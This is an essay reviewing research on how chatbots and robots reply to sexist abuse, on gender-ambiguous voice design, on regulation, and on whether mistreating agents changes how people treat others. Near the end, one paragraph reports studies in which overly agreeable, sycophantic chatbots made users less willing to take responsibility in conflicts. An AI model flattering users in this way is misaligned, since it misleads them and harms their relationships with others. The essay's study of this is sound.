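*Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) measured how real users behaved after a chatbot responded to their abuse. The chatbot was available to Alexa users in the United States in the summer of 2020, as part of the Alexa Prize competition. When a user said something offensive, usually sexual, the chatbot answered with one of several strategies and used the same one for the rest of the conversation. The table gives the share of conversations in which the user offended again.

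| Reply | Conversations | Offended again, % |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to discuss it | 1,724 | 92 |
| Asked why the user had said it | 1,755 | 95 |
| Declined and changed the subject | 1,759 | 47 |
| Rebuked the user and changed the subject | 1,859 | 47 |
| Showed empathy and changed the subject | 1,814 | 43 |
| Declined, used the user's name and changed the subject | 860 | 41 |

Changing the subject roughly halved the rate of further abuse, a far larger difference than any other in the table. The agent did this by asking a new question, such as who the user's favourite musician was. When it didn't, users had to choose the next topic themselves, and most returned to the same one. Asking users why they had made an abusive remark invited them to repeat it.

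Users who stopped offending after a bare refusal also left after about one more turn, compared with 13.5 turns when the chatbot changed the subject. So the polite refusal that raters liked best in 2019 did badly by itself, both at stopping abuse and at keeping users.

The most useful result for designers concerns the rebuke, which told users that their remark was suggestive and that they shouldn't be talking about such things. Users reoffended no more often after a rebuke than after a polite refusal with the same change of subject. Those who stopped offending stayed for 12.3 turns after a rebuke and 13.5 after a polite refusal, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment therefore gives little support to the objection that rebukes, at least mild ones, drive people away. But every rebuke came with a new question, so the experiment can't show what a rebuke does alone. Other evidence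 is mixed. Cercas Curry and Rieser cite one study in which telling pupils off didn't reduce their abuse of a teaching agent, and another in which rebukes reduced hate speech on Twitter.

Empathy had an advantage of about 3 percentage points, which would not remain significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons. Its wording is also a problem, because the chatbot said, "If I could talk about it I would, but I really can't", and apologised for disappointing the user. This sounds like regret at not being allowed to join in when Alexa's female voice says it to someone who has just made a sexual remark. The apology didn't seem to provoke more abuse, although hostility was more common after apologies in the 2023 chat logs.

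Using the user's name also seemed to help a little, but the agent could do this only with people who had volunteered a name, and they may have been more cooperative from the start.

Li and colleagues warned against adopting the smoothest strategy just because it works. If a female-voiced assistant changes the subject without objecting, users may conclude that harassment goes unnoticed among people too. The study's results suggest that companies can have an assistant object briefly and then change the subject without measurably increasing abuse. The experiment followed each conversation only to its end, so it can't show whether the same users were abusive again the next day.

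### Can a robot's reply change what onlookers think?

In a 2021 experiment, Winkle and colleagues tested whether a female-presenting robot would gain or lose credibility with people who heard it stand up to sexism. Winkle later explained in ISPR's *Can feminist robots challenge our biases?* (2022) that a robot meant to motivate people needs some social credibility.

The researchers showed 311 pupils aged 10 to 15 at a Swedish school a video of Sara, a talking robot head with a female face and voice. Sara encouraged a young man and a young woman to study robotics at a Stockholm university. It said it would especially like to work with girls, because "the future is too important to be left to men". The man answered, "Shut up you fucking idiot, girls should be in the kitchen." Each pupil then saw Sara give one of three replies.

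- **Avoidant:** "I won't respond to that."
- **Reasoned:** "That's not true, gender balanced teams make better robots."
- **Aggressive:** "No! You are an idiot. I wouldn't want to work with you anyway!"

Pupils under 13 saw a milder version in which the man called the robot's speech stupid but said nothing about kitchens. They made up 183 of the 301 pupils in the analysis, so most pupils heard an insult that wasn't explicitly sexist.

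Girls rated the robot as most expert, trustworthy and caring when it gave a reason, less so when it was aggressive, and least so when it avoided the issue. The reply made no difference to the boys' ratings. This is further evidence that an agent doesn't have to be meek to be liked.

However, girls who saw the aggressive reply became less interested in learning about robotics, with their average falling from 2.42 to 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 4. They also agreed more strongly that it was important to encourage girls to study computer science. Winkle and colleagues suggest that the girls may have seen the robot as a kind of teacher and imagined it calling them idiots too. In their comments, some girls said the reply was too strong, while others, mostly those who wrote in English rather than Swedish, approved of it. Boys' interest fell after the two calmer replies but not significantly after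 the aggressive one, perhaps because they found the insult entertaining.

Before and after the video, the pupils rated how much they agreed that girls find computer science harder than boys do. The result that attracted most interest was that average agreement fell from 1.66 to 1.41 (p = 0.023) among the 41 boys who saw the reasoned reply. Winkle and colleagues conclude that robots may be able to correct such assumptions.

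One small change is weak evidence for that conclusion. The researchers compared answers before and after the video on four questions, for boys and girls separately and for three replies. That makes 24 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one result like this. They also didn't test whether the boys who saw the reasoned reply changed more than the boys who saw the other two, so they can't show that the reply was responsible. The reply was about mixed teams making better robots and didn't address whether girls find the subject difficult.

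### The same robot in three countries

Winkle, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*, repeated the experiment with 225 adults at universities in Sweden, the United States and Japan. All saw the version with the remark about the kitchen, dubbed or subtitled where necessary.

The reasoned reply again made the robot more credible than the avoidant reply did, this time among men as well as women. The data were about eight times as likely if the two replies differed in credibility as if they didn't. The result didn't appear to depend on the country, although the three countries differ considerably in their attitudes to gender. Winkle and colleagues write that the reasoned reply also made the robot more credible than the aggressive one did, but their statistical comparison of those two was inconclusive.

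This time, nobody's bias changed noticeably, whichever reply they saw. Winkle and colleagues suggest that children change their minds more easily than adults. That may be true, but the evidence from the boys was weak, so the earlier effect may not have been real. The viewers also answered immediately after a short video. One sentence from a robot probably isn't enough to change attitudes lastingly, and detecting a lasting change would require a later follow-up.

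It is also unclear whether the robot gained credibility by breaking a rule about how women should behave, as the paper's title implies, because neither experiment included a male robot. The reasoned reply might have raised a male robot's credibility just as much, since giving a relevant reason shows that a robot has understood the remark, while it could say "I won't respond to that" without understanding anything.

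The adults also chose how the robot should respond from four options. The most popular was empathy without an apology, chosen by 55 per cent of men and 70 per cent of women in Sweden, 63 and 82 per cent in the United States, and 43 and 57 per cent in Japan. No woman in Sweden or the United States wanted an apology, but about a quarter of the women in Japan did. This counts against copying the apologetic agents from the 2020 experiment, particularly with a female voice. But the options didn't include the reasoned reply, which had helped the robot's credibility most.

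### Ending the conversation

An agent can also stop replying. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end chats in its consumer apps. The main reason it gave in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) was the models' possible welfare, rather than the treatment of women. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether Claude had any moral status, but considered this a precaution with little downside. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 had shown what Anthropic called "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations when it could.

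Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. It may not do so if someone might be about to harm themselves or others. The user can't send more messages in an ended chat, but can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

The cases Anthropic described for Claude ending a conversation were mainly persistent requests for toxic content, such as sexual material involving children, though it also mentioned abuse. Ordinary users will rarely see this feature. When a reporter for The Decoder tried to trigger it, Claude kept chatting (*Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*).

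Anthropic has since prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, in a policy announced on 8 October 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, 2026). The policy exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction and testing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026), the rule took effect on 12 November and covers all Anthropic's products, while chats can be ended on Claude.ai and in the programming tool Claude Code. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, notes that ending the chat is the main means of enforcement and that the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users.

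The rule covers only extreme and repeated cruelty, so a single sexist remark is unlikely to break it, and Claude still needs a way to reply. Ending a chat stops the abuse there, but a user who can immediately open another may carry on. Some might even treat being cut off as a win. Anthropic could test whether ending chats reduces abuse by comparing users' behavior in the weeks after Claude ends a chat with their behavior in the weeks after it rebukes them and changes the subject.

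## Can gender-neutral or counter-stereotypical design weaken stereotypes?

Designers can face a dilemma when they choose an agent's voice, body and job. People may accept an agent more readily if it fits their gender stereotypes, but such an agent may also confirm those stereotypes. Fossa and Sucameli imagine a company making an assistant that helps people change a tyre or the oil. If customers think of mechanics as men, a low-pitched voice could make the assistant seem more competent. Fossa and Sucameli call the strategy of matching a design to users' stereotypes "bias alignment".

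*The effect of service robot occupational gender stereotypes on customers' willingness* reports that customers were more willing to use a robot whose gender matched the stereotype for its job, apparently because they trusted it more and expected it to perform better.

Companies may gain less than they hope from stereotypical design, though. In Perugia and Lisy's tally of experiments with humanoid robots, the robot's gender by itself never affected likability or acceptance. In one study Widder describes, people even seemed more willing to learn from a robot whose gender did not fit the stereotype for the task.

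### Four answers to the dilemma

The worry is that agents that confirm stereotypes also strengthen them outside the interaction, which Fossa and Sucameli call the feedback hypothesis. In 2022 they knew of no hard evidence for it, but thought it plausible enough to take seriously. They compare four design options.

The best argument for exploiting stereotypes in design is that designers did not invent them. On this view, an assistant only reflects society, and people who dislike what it reflects should change society instead of blaming the designers. The argument is most attractive when the agent does something valuable, such as giving medical advice that patients need to trust. But a product that people use every day may also strengthen the stereotypes it reflects. Fossa and Sucameli imagine a firm that gives its executives, mostly older white men, a female secretary agent because they associate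 the job with women. If using it strengthens that association, women at the firm may find it harder to become executives.

An agent without gender cues gives users little basis for applying gender stereotypes, and "no gender cues" is a clear rule for a company to follow. But the rule may be impossible to follow, because people can infer a gender from the agent's job alone. Fossa and Sucameli expect users to find an agent without gender cues artificial and reject it, but they support this with a thought experiment rather than a test.

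Fossa and Sucameli prefer to keep gender cues and remove only the demeaning ones, because this preserves the cues' supposed benefits. They see nothing wrong with a female agent handling customer service for a women's sauna, but they object to Cyberella, a virtual presenter in a short skirt and high heels. This approach requires designers to decide which cues are harmful, which is easy for Cyberella but much harder for a polite female voice that sets reminders.

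A firm could challenge stereotypes by giving its executives a male secretary agent, which might make them notice their assumption that secretaries are women. But users may dislike this, and a company that quietly tries to improve its customers' morals is being paternalistic. Fossa and Sucameli would consider this approach only if the company were open about it and targeted biases that society already widely condemns.

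The charge that counter-stereotypical design is paternalistic seems weaker than Fossa and Sucameli suggest, because a female secretary agent also influences its users. A company that picks one to increase sales rarely tells customers why, so an objection to secrecy would apply to both designs. Widder takes a firmer line and argues that roboticists should resist exploiting gender norms even where exploiting them improves the interaction.

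These arguments can't settle whether removing gender or challenging stereotypes would change what people believe about men and women. Most experiments on neutral design have instead tested whether people still see a gender in the agent, which is an easier question to answer.

### How to make an ambiguous voice

A voice sounds male or female mainly because of its pitch and its formants, which are the resonances that the throat and mouth add to vowels. Men have longer vocal tracts on average, so their formants are lower, and women's are roughly 15 to 20 percent higher. A pitch of 145 to 165 hertz, midway between typical male and female voices, tends to sound ambiguous, but a convincingly gender-neutral voice requires adjusting the formants as well.

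Mooshammer and Etzrodt made many variants of a single synthetic Google voice by shifting both properties. They tested these on listeners, then chose a male, a female and an ambiguous version. Because all three came from the same voice, they shared an accent and manner of speaking.

In the main experiment, 343 German speakers each heard one version introduce itself as an assistant called Kim, a name that Germans give to both boys and girls. Kim then told them a fact about aeroplanes, love or penguins, which the researchers chose as male, female and neutral topics. Participants rated the voice's gender from 1 (male) to 5 (female), as well as its "expressive" traits (close to warmth) and "instrumental" traits (close to competence). The table gives the averages, all on five-point scales.

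| Voice | Perceived gender | Expressive | Instrumental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 1.22 | 2.05 | 3.21 |
| Ambiguous | 2.82 | 2.28 | 2.97 |
| Female | 4.90 | 2.47 | 3.25 |

On average, listeners rated the ambiguous voice close to the middle of the gender scale, but only 20 per cent chose the midpoint. Of the rest, 46 per cent of all listeners leaned towards male and 34 per cent towards female, although most of them chose the milder options. The midpoint also meant "I cannot judge", so some of the 20 per cent may just have been unsure.

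Q, a voice designed to sound gender-ambiguous, did better. According to two of its producers, half of 4,500 people rated it as ambiguous, and the rest split evenly between male and female. As with the androgynous agent in the 2012 study of abuse, an average rating near the middle may only mean that some people judged the voice male and others judged it female.

The ambiguous voice fell between the other two on expressive traits. On instrumental traits, the female voice scored as high as the male one, but the ambiguous voice scored lowest, significantly below the female voice. In this experiment, choosing a male voice over a female one would not have made an assistant seem more capable, and choosing an ambiguous voice might have made it seem slightly less so.

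### Ambiguous is not genderless

Sutton argued in a 2020 essay that a voice can be acoustically ambiguous without being genderless, because listeners also infer gender from the topic, the voice's name and the object it comes from. People may start to hear an ambiguous voice as a woman's if the topic is stereotypically female.

Mooshammer and Etzrodt's results support this only in part. The topic participants were assigned made no significant difference to the gender they heard, but the gender they associated with the topic made a large and significant one. Those who considered their topic female rated the ambiguous voice about two points more female than those who considered it male. Mooshammer and Etzrodt conclude that context shapes perception, but the influence could also run the other way, since someone who hears the voice as male may then consider the topic more masculine. Comparing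 the randomly assigned topics avoids that problem, and this comparison showed no clear effect. However, only 113 people heard the ambiguous voice, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Grammar can also strengthen the tendency to see robots as male by default, according to *(Hu)man-Like Robots*. The word for "robot" is masculine in German and Italian, so a manufacturer may gender a neutral product just by calling it a robot in those languages.

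A gender-ambiguous voice can weaken the gendered impression that a robot's body gives. University of Gothenburg's *Combating stereotypes with gender neutral social robots* describes an experiment by robot-voice researcher Ilaria Torre. People who saw a masculine or feminine robot body were less likely to assign the robot a gender when its voice was ambiguous than when it was male or female. In *Sketching Robots*, De Cet, Sturdee and colleagues asked people to draw the robot they imagined behind a voice. The researchers think ambiguous voices could reduce gender bias even in stereotyped roles such as security guard or secretary.

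The drawing study is one of four in De Cet's (2026) thesis, *Robot Voices Matter More Than You Think*. In both the drawings and a later study in which people built physical robots, ambiguous voices led to less clearly gendered designs, but people still tended to treat robots as male by default.

De Cet also tested whether ambiguous voices make technology more inclusive, with less encouraging results. Non-binary listeners could be more critical of these voices than other listeners were. Similarly, non-binary participants in the avatar experiment did not favour the neutral faces. One explanation is that "ambiguous" describes a sound while "non-binary" describes a person's identity, as De Cet notes when defining the terms. A voice made by averaging men's and women's voices doesn't necessarily represent people who are neither. De Cet concludes that such voices won't make technology more inclusive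 unless designers work with the communities concerned.

De Cet still lists the effect of gender-ambiguous voices on stereotyping as a question for future work. These voices could prevent some harm, but they may do little to weaken existing stereotypes. An assistant that doesn't sound like a woman stops adding to the association between women and service, but it doesn't give people a reason to revise what they already believe.

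### Robots that argue against stereotypes

A counter-stereotypical agent does not fit the stereotype of its assigned gender, as with a female construction robot. Designers can also have an agent argue against stereotypes aloud. In either case, users might admire the agent but keep their beliefs about people, so researchers have to measure those beliefs separately from ratings of the agent.

Galatolo, Melsión and colleagues (2022), in *The Right (Wo)Man for the Job?*, recruited 400 adults to watch videos of a talking robot head with a male or female face and voice. The robot brought up the shortage of women in science and technology, or of men taking parental leave. An actor replied that women probably weren't as good at these subjects, or that men probably weren't as good at childcare. The robot disagreed and gave reasons, such as the new ideas that mixed teams bring.

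Before the argument, participants found the male and female robots equally credible and likeable. Afterwards, if the robot had defended fathers, women liked it more than men did, and men were less impressed than women when that robot was male. The female robot seemed slightly less credible when it spoke up for women in science, but the difference was barely significant. Participants also thought male robots of this kind could have more impact on society than female ones.

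Galatolo and colleagues themselves raise the problem that a company wanting to promote equality might choose a male robot because people expect men to have more influence. This is the designer's dilemma again, since the company would be relying on a stereotype to fight one.

But neither robot significantly changed participants' views in any version of the video. Participants said before and after watching whether one sex finds the activity harder, and whether it is important to encourage that sex to take it up. Galatolo and colleagues had hoped to repeat the small change that Winkle and colleagues saw among schoolboys.

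Participants already agreed strongly that such encouragement was important, so answers to the second question had little room to improve. Those who saw less need for encouragement, and so had the most to learn, tended to find the robot less credible, though the correlation was weak (about −0.2).

### Experiments in which beliefs did change

Song-Nichols and Young (2020), in *Gendered Robots Can Change Children's Gender Stereotyping*, had more success with 45 children aged six to eight. Each child watched one of two 90-second cartoons about three female robots. In one, the robots were a truck driver, a construction worker and a scientist, with hobbies such as fixing cars. In the other, they were a house cleaner, a nurse and a secretary, with hobbies such as baking cookies. Before and after watching, the children answered 36 questions about whether only men, only women, or both should do various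 jobs and activities.

Before watching a cartoon, children gave stereotyped answers to 46 per cent of the questions. The share fell to 41 per cent after the counter-stereotypical cartoon and rose to 52 per cent after the stereotypical one. Each change was about two answers per child.

The difference between the groups remained when Song-Nichols and Young left out the twelve questions about robots. It also remained when they left out the jobs and activities in the cartoon, so the children were not just repeating what they had seen. The experiment assigned children to the two cartoons at random, and the rise after the stereotypical cartoon is some of the most direct evidence for the feedback hypothesis.

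The change in the children's answers may not have depended much on robots. Song-Nichols and Young acknowledge that any cartoon character with an obvious gender might have worked as well, and earlier studies with human role models had changed children's answers in similar ways. The children answered straight after watching, so the effect may have lasted only minutes.

The World Economic Forum's *How TV is having a positive effect on children's perception of gender* (2018) describes an even smaller pilot study, in which 21 children watched scenes from a television series where an android called PAL explores whether to be a boy or a girl. The researchers reported a promising effect on attitudes to gender, but during the session they also asked the children whether PAL should choose, and why. A conversation like that with an adult could change a child's answers even if the story had no android.

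*Implications of AI Bias in HRI* (Hitron, Morag and Erel, 2023) describes an experiment with a robot that had no gender and did not look human. The robot moderated debates between 33 pairs, each a man and a woman, by turning towards whoever should speak. In one version it gave the man two minutes and the woman 65 seconds, then declared him the winner. In another it favoured the woman in the same way, and in a third it gave both equal time and declared a tie.

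Afterwards, the 66 participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words. In one part, they pressed one key for men's names and leadership words such as "ambitious", and another for women's names and support words such as "helpful". The other part reversed the pairings. People who associate leadership with men should be slower in the reversed part. The table gives average reaction times in milliseconds.

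| Robot favoured | Stereotyped pairing | Reversed pairing | Extra time for reversed pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man | 976 | 1,147 | 171 |
| Neither | 1,026 | 1,100 | 73 |
| The woman | 957 | 926 | −31 |

Hitron and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the robot that favoured women eliminated stereotypical thinking. They did not test participants before the debate, and with only 22 people in each group, some of the gap could come from differences that already existed. The test also measured how fast people paired words shortly after seeing a man or a woman win, so it does not show what they would think of a female manager a month later.

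The experiment is more troubling as a model for design. The robot that favoured women gave men about half as much time as it gave women, through no fault of the men, yet 15 of the 22 participants in that group described it as objective. Only four people in the whole experiment suspected bias. A company that followed Fossa and Sucameli's advice would have to disclose the favouritism, and nobody knows whether the effect would persist once users knew.

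Galatolo and colleagues suggest that adults are more set in their views than children, which could explain why the cartoon worked and their robot didn't. The methods also differed, since the children saw examples of female robots doing certain jobs and the adults heard a robot win an argument. To separate the effects of age and method, researchers could show both age groups both kinds of video, with a human version of each, and question them again some weeks later.

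### Letting users choose, or making the agent less human

Companies can also let users choose the voice. Apple has done this with Siri since 2021 and later added an ambiguous voice in English. The company then no longer suggests that an assistant should be a woman, but users may still believe it and choose accordingly. In an earlier study by De Cet, Swedish participants disliked female voices for cleaning robots because of the stereotype, while Italian participants described female voices as kinder and more pleasant in helping roles. If the link that Pinelli and colleagues found between hostile sexism and preferences for an agent's gender holds up, offering a choice may also have the least effect on people with the strongest stereotypes.

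Assigning voices at random, as Google used to do, would expose more people to a voice they wouldn't have picked. It is also less intrusive than designing a persona to correct users, as long as they can change the voice afterwards.

Designers could also make the agent less like a person. Fossa and Sucameli suggest that even an agent with a gender could occasionally remind users that it is a machine. One result suggests this might reduce the agent's influence. Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 2,065 American adults, in which a chatbot's answer contained an unsupported sexist stereotype. Politically conservative women, but not liberal women or conservative men, found the stereotype more accurate when the chatbot had lifelike features, partly because they trusted it more. *Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women's Belief in Sexist Stereotypes* reports the same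 pattern for a stereotype about gender and maths across four experiments with 2,774 people.

A less humanlike chatbot might therefore do less harm when it repeats a stereotype, but it might also be less persuasive when it challenges one. Designers who want to avoid harm and those who want to change minds could reach opposite conclusions about how human an agent should seem.

A machine-like design doesn't guarantee neutrality either. Widder describes a study in which people named a robot with no human features. Most chose neutral or male names, and only 1 per cent chose a female one. Such a design avoids the stereotype of the female servant but keeps the assumption that technology is male.

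### Should the law require it?

In the UTS article, Vijeyarasa argues that better design and voluntary codes won't be enough, and wants legislation to treat gendered harm as high-risk, require gender-based impact assessments, and make companies show they have minimised it or face penalties. Canada already requires gender-based assessments for government systems, but not for private companies. Australia has signalled that it will rely on its existing laws.

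In the European Union, the AI Act bans systems with unacceptable risks and makes risk assessments compulsory for high-risk uses. On Vijeyarasa's reading, most assistants will not count as high-risk, and an assistant that reinforces a stereotype or makes verbal abuse seem normal does not pose enough risk to be banned. The ban would cover only extreme cases, such as a voice assistant that distorts a person's behaviour and promotes dangerous conduct.

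An objection to a legal duty is that the evidence of harm is too thin to support one. Fossa and Sucameli, who favour regulation in principle, admitted that hard evidence for the feedback hypothesis is lacking. Some of the abuse figures that Vijeyarasa cites seem to come from old or narrow studies. The experiment with cartoon robots is better evidence of harm, but it involved 45 children and found a change of about two answers per child. A company ordered to minimise the harm its assistant does to women's standing could not currently measure that harm, and a court could not easily tell whether the company had succeeded.

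Supporters of regulation can answer that the evidence is thin partly because companies keep the relevant data private. This is a good argument for the assessments but a weaker one for the penalties. Before requiring any particular design, a law could require the makers of widely used assistants to publish how often users abuse the assistants and to test whether a female default makes a difference. This would be useful even if the tests found no harm.

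Vijeyarasa accepts that even assistants gendered as female can help women, and cites chatbots in Kenya that have improved young people's access to information about sexual and reproductive health. A ban on female personas could block useful services as well as demeaning ones.

Somebody would still have to carry out the assessments. Fossa and Sucameli ask whether the public could trust a company's own ethics committee, and whether a central agency could review every social robot without holding back the industry. Giving independent researchers access to the companies' test results would help the public trust the assessments, and it would avoid holding back the industry because nobody would have to approve each product in advance.

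## Does the way people treat agents change how they treat other people?

Vijeyarasa argues for regulation partly on the grounds that people who insult a female-voiced machine learn to treat women the same way. If that is true, the abuse harms women even though the machine has no feelings.

Using virtual assistants could change how people treat each other in several ways. Someone who gives a device orders all day may get out of the habit of saying please. Users may also learn that rudeness has no consequences, because the assistant keeps working however they speak to it. An assistant with a female voice that always obeys might confirm the stereotype that women are there to serve, even for users who are never rude. Abuse may also affect bystanders, such as a girl who hears her brother call Alexa a bitch.

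Other people think that abusing an agent is harmless or even useful, because someone who shouts at a chatbot may have less anger left for colleagues. Guingrich and Graziano's *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* calls this effect "relief" and the opposite effect "practice".

| View | What should happen after people insult a female-voiced agent |
|---|---|
| Habit | They become ruder to people, especially in exchanges that resemble those with the agent |
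| Lesson that abuse has no cost | They become ruder to people if the agent put up with the insults, but less so if it objected |
| Confirmed stereotype | They see women as more servile, and so do polite users of the same voice |
| Harm to bystanders | People who overhear the insults suffer or change, even if the insulter doesn't |
| Letting off steam | They become kinder to people |
| No effect | They treat people as before |

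If the way people treat agents affects how they treat other people, only an effect through gender stereotypes implies, without a further assumption, that women will be treated worse than men. A habit of being rude to agents could just as well make someone ruder to everybody.

Strait and colleagues found on Twitter that the same people abuse both agents and humans. This isn't enough to show that abusing agents makes people more abusive to humans, because people who are abusive to everyone would produce the same pattern.

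Guingrich and Graziano are sceptical that venting brings relief, citing research on catharsis which suggests that acting out anger doesn't reduce later aggression and can increase it. Luria and colleagues, however, designed a cushion for venting anger. It vibrates when someone sticks a sharp tool into it, and shakes harder with each new tool until they all fall out. They also suggested a humanlike bust that reacts to thrown knives. The catharsis research casts doubt on the theory behind such devices, but it doesn't directly test what happens after people insult a chatbot.

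### The moral arguments

The philosophical debate starts from Immanuel Kant's view that people have no duties to animals but should still be kind to them. Discussing a man who shoots a dog that can no longer work, Kant warned that "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Flattery sets out the reasoning in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*. People who regularly treat animals badly become more likely to treat humans badly. People ought to avoid anything that has this effect, so they ought to avoid treating animals badly.

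Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, applied this argument to robots and suggested that the law might one day protect them much as it protects animals. Darling's main example is parents who stop a toddler from kicking a robotic pet. They want to save an expensive toy, but they also don't want the child to go on to kick a cat or another child. Darling adds that a child who loves a robot at home might be traumatised by watching older children "torture" one. When videos of people torturing Pleo, a robot dinosaur, appeared online, some viewers were amused and others accused the video makers of horrible cruelty.

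Beating a dog could well harden a person, because they have to ignore or enjoy its pain. A robot feels no pain, so the argument about cruelty to animals extends to robots only if people respond to them as though they could suffer. That is more plausible for a robot animal that cries out than for an assistant that answers an insult with a web search.

Flattery defends the argument, but he points out that anyone who accepts it also has some reason not to build such lifelike robots. By the same reasoning, a company worried about how users treat its assistant's female persona could drop the persona.

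Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, asks what abusing a robot reveals about the person. He avoids relying on claims about habits because researchers still disagree about whether violent games and pornography change behaviour. His example is a man who speaks politely to his white robot butler but swears at his black one and beats it. Sparrow expects many people to find this racist and wrong, whether or not it affects how the man treats humans. Sparrow (2023), in *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*, makes the same point about someone who treats "male" robots well and "female" ones badly, which looks obviously sexist.

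A critic can reply that a wrong needs a victim, and a machine that feels nothing can't be one. Sparrow agrees that cruelty doesn't hurt the robot but compares it to an attempted murder that had no chance of success, which still shows bad character. The comparison isn't very convincing, because most people who swear at Siri, unlike a would-be murderer, know there is no victim. Sparrow argues more persuasively that only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing" a robot, even one they know can't feel.

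This argument covers less everyday abuse than the examples suggest. The butler's owner reveals his sexism by treating two similar machines differently, but many people use only one assistant. A single insult doesn't show whether they would have been nicer to a male voice, and someone who swears after the third misheard address may just be annoyed. If abuse only reveals sexism that a person already has, preventing it won't make that person less sexist. A law meant to protect women from the effects of such abuse needs evidence that the abuse has those effects.

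Sparrow thinks that cruelty to robots can be a vice but that kindness to them isn't a virtue, because real kindness requires understanding what would actually help someone. Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, rejects this asymmetry, partly because cruelty also requires understanding, such as knowing how to damage the robot. *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether observers condemn vice towards robots more readily than they praise virtue. The results did not confirm Sparrow's view. The dispute matters for whether parents should make children say please to Alexa. For Sparrow, being polite to a machine isn't admirable, but it might still be good practice for being polite to people.

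### What children pick up from assistants

Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, tested whether 22 children aged five to ten would carry a way of speaking over from an agent to a person. An animated agent on a tablet told each child that it sometimes spoke very slowly, and that saying "bungo" would remind it to speed up. All the children learned to do this, and 14 needed no reminder.

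The children then talked to a second agent, to a parent and to a researcher they didn't know. All three sometimes slowed down without mentioning the word "bungo". Seventeen of the 22 children said it to the second agent, and 13 of 19 said it to their parent. Only four of 22 said it to the researcher, and most of the others waited politely for the researcher to finish a very slow question. When parents repeated the test at home, 11 of 20 children used the word.

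Children can pick up a phrase from a machine and use it with a person, but these children also changed how they said it. They said "bungo" to the agents matter-of-factly, while 11 of the 13 who said it to a parent did so playfully, and several parents called it an inside joke.

The experiment probably overstates how much children carry speech habits from agents over to people in daily life, because the parents were imitating the agent. One girl told her mother, "You're not a robot, mama!" The study also had no comparison group that learned the word from a person, so it can't show whether children copy machines more or less than they copy people. And a nonsense word isn't rude, so a child who repeats it may still know not to repeat an insult. According to GeekWire, Hiniker cautioned that assistants might still influence children's habits in subtle ways.

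The evidence on rudeness is weaker. Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2020 study by Garg and Sengupta, who followed 18 families with a voice assistant for an average of 58 weeks, using interviews and recordings. Garg and Sengupta concluded that the aggressive tone children used for loud commands often carried over into conversations with friends and family. One parent said their son shouted when nobody listened to him because shouting worked with Google. But children without voice assistants also shout at their parents, and the study had no comparison group of similar families without an assistant, so it is hard to know how much the device contributed.

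The "bungo" study by Hiniker and colleagues isn't evidence that an aggressive tone carries over to people, although Guingrich and Graziano also cite it for that claim. The study didn't test aggression, and the children mostly used the word affectionately with their parents. Neither study was designed to find out how children treat women and girls in particular.

### Experiments with adults

Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, came closest to testing whether mistreating an agent affects how people treat a person. They recruited American supervisors online and had them use ChatGPT to draft a public statement for a toy company and to discuss an ethical dilemma. They randomly assigned each participant to express anger at its answers, to blame it and tell it to feel ashamed, to praise it and tell it to feel proud, or to stay neutral. The participants then wrote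 to an imaginary subordinate called Jamie, who had admitted forgetting a critical step in testing a product.

The researchers analysed 151 of these emails. Those from people who had blamed ChatGPT averaged 2.21 for negative emotion, compared with 1.38 for those from people who had praised it, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. The blame group's emails were also more hostile.

Bernays and colleagues conclude that people become more hostile after blaming ChatGPT, but the difference they report is between blaming and praising it. Blame did not differ significantly from a neutral tone, so the difference may have arisen because praise made people kinder. They also report no effect of expressing anger, which is probably closer than blame to what makes people swear at an assistant.

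The two tasks were also very similar, since people told ChatGPT off for poor work and then had to respond to Jamie's poor work. They may have stayed in the same role for a few minutes without changing how they treat real colleagues. Jamie could be a man or a woman, so the experiment also can't show whether women would be treated more harshly than men.

In two preregistered experiments with 1,261 people, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024, *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*) had participants do a creative task with a partner and then rate another person's work. The partner was always the language model GPT-4, but some participants believed it was a human called Alex. Those who thought they had worked with an AI had written more demanding messages, although no one had told them to be rude, and they rated the other person's work more harshly, by 0.24 standard deviations. With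 a difference of that size, a random person from the AI group would be a harsher judge than a random person from the other group about 57 per cent of the time.

This fits the idea that a brusque manner carries over from machines to people. However, the researchers varied what participants believed about the partner, not how they treated it. The other group may have been in a generous mood because they believed they had worked with a friendly human, in which case the AI group wasn't unusually harsh.

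In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this kind of carry-over "norm leakage" and suspect that overly agreeable chatbots make it worse. They describe experiments in which a single conversation with such a chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. This partly supports the idea that people learn from an agent that never objects, but the chatbots in these experiments were agreeing with users about their disputes with other people, not tolerating insults.

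Several larger experiments instead test what people do after an agent treats them badly. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, had 4,171 people play economic games. Those who had met uncooperative bots later cooperated less with humans, but uncooperative humans had a lasting effect too. Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced indifference*, found in four experiments with 2,425 people that those given an unfair share by an AI were less likely to act for others' benefit afterwards than those given one by a human. These results make short-term spillover more believable, but they don't show that abusing an agent changes the person who does it.

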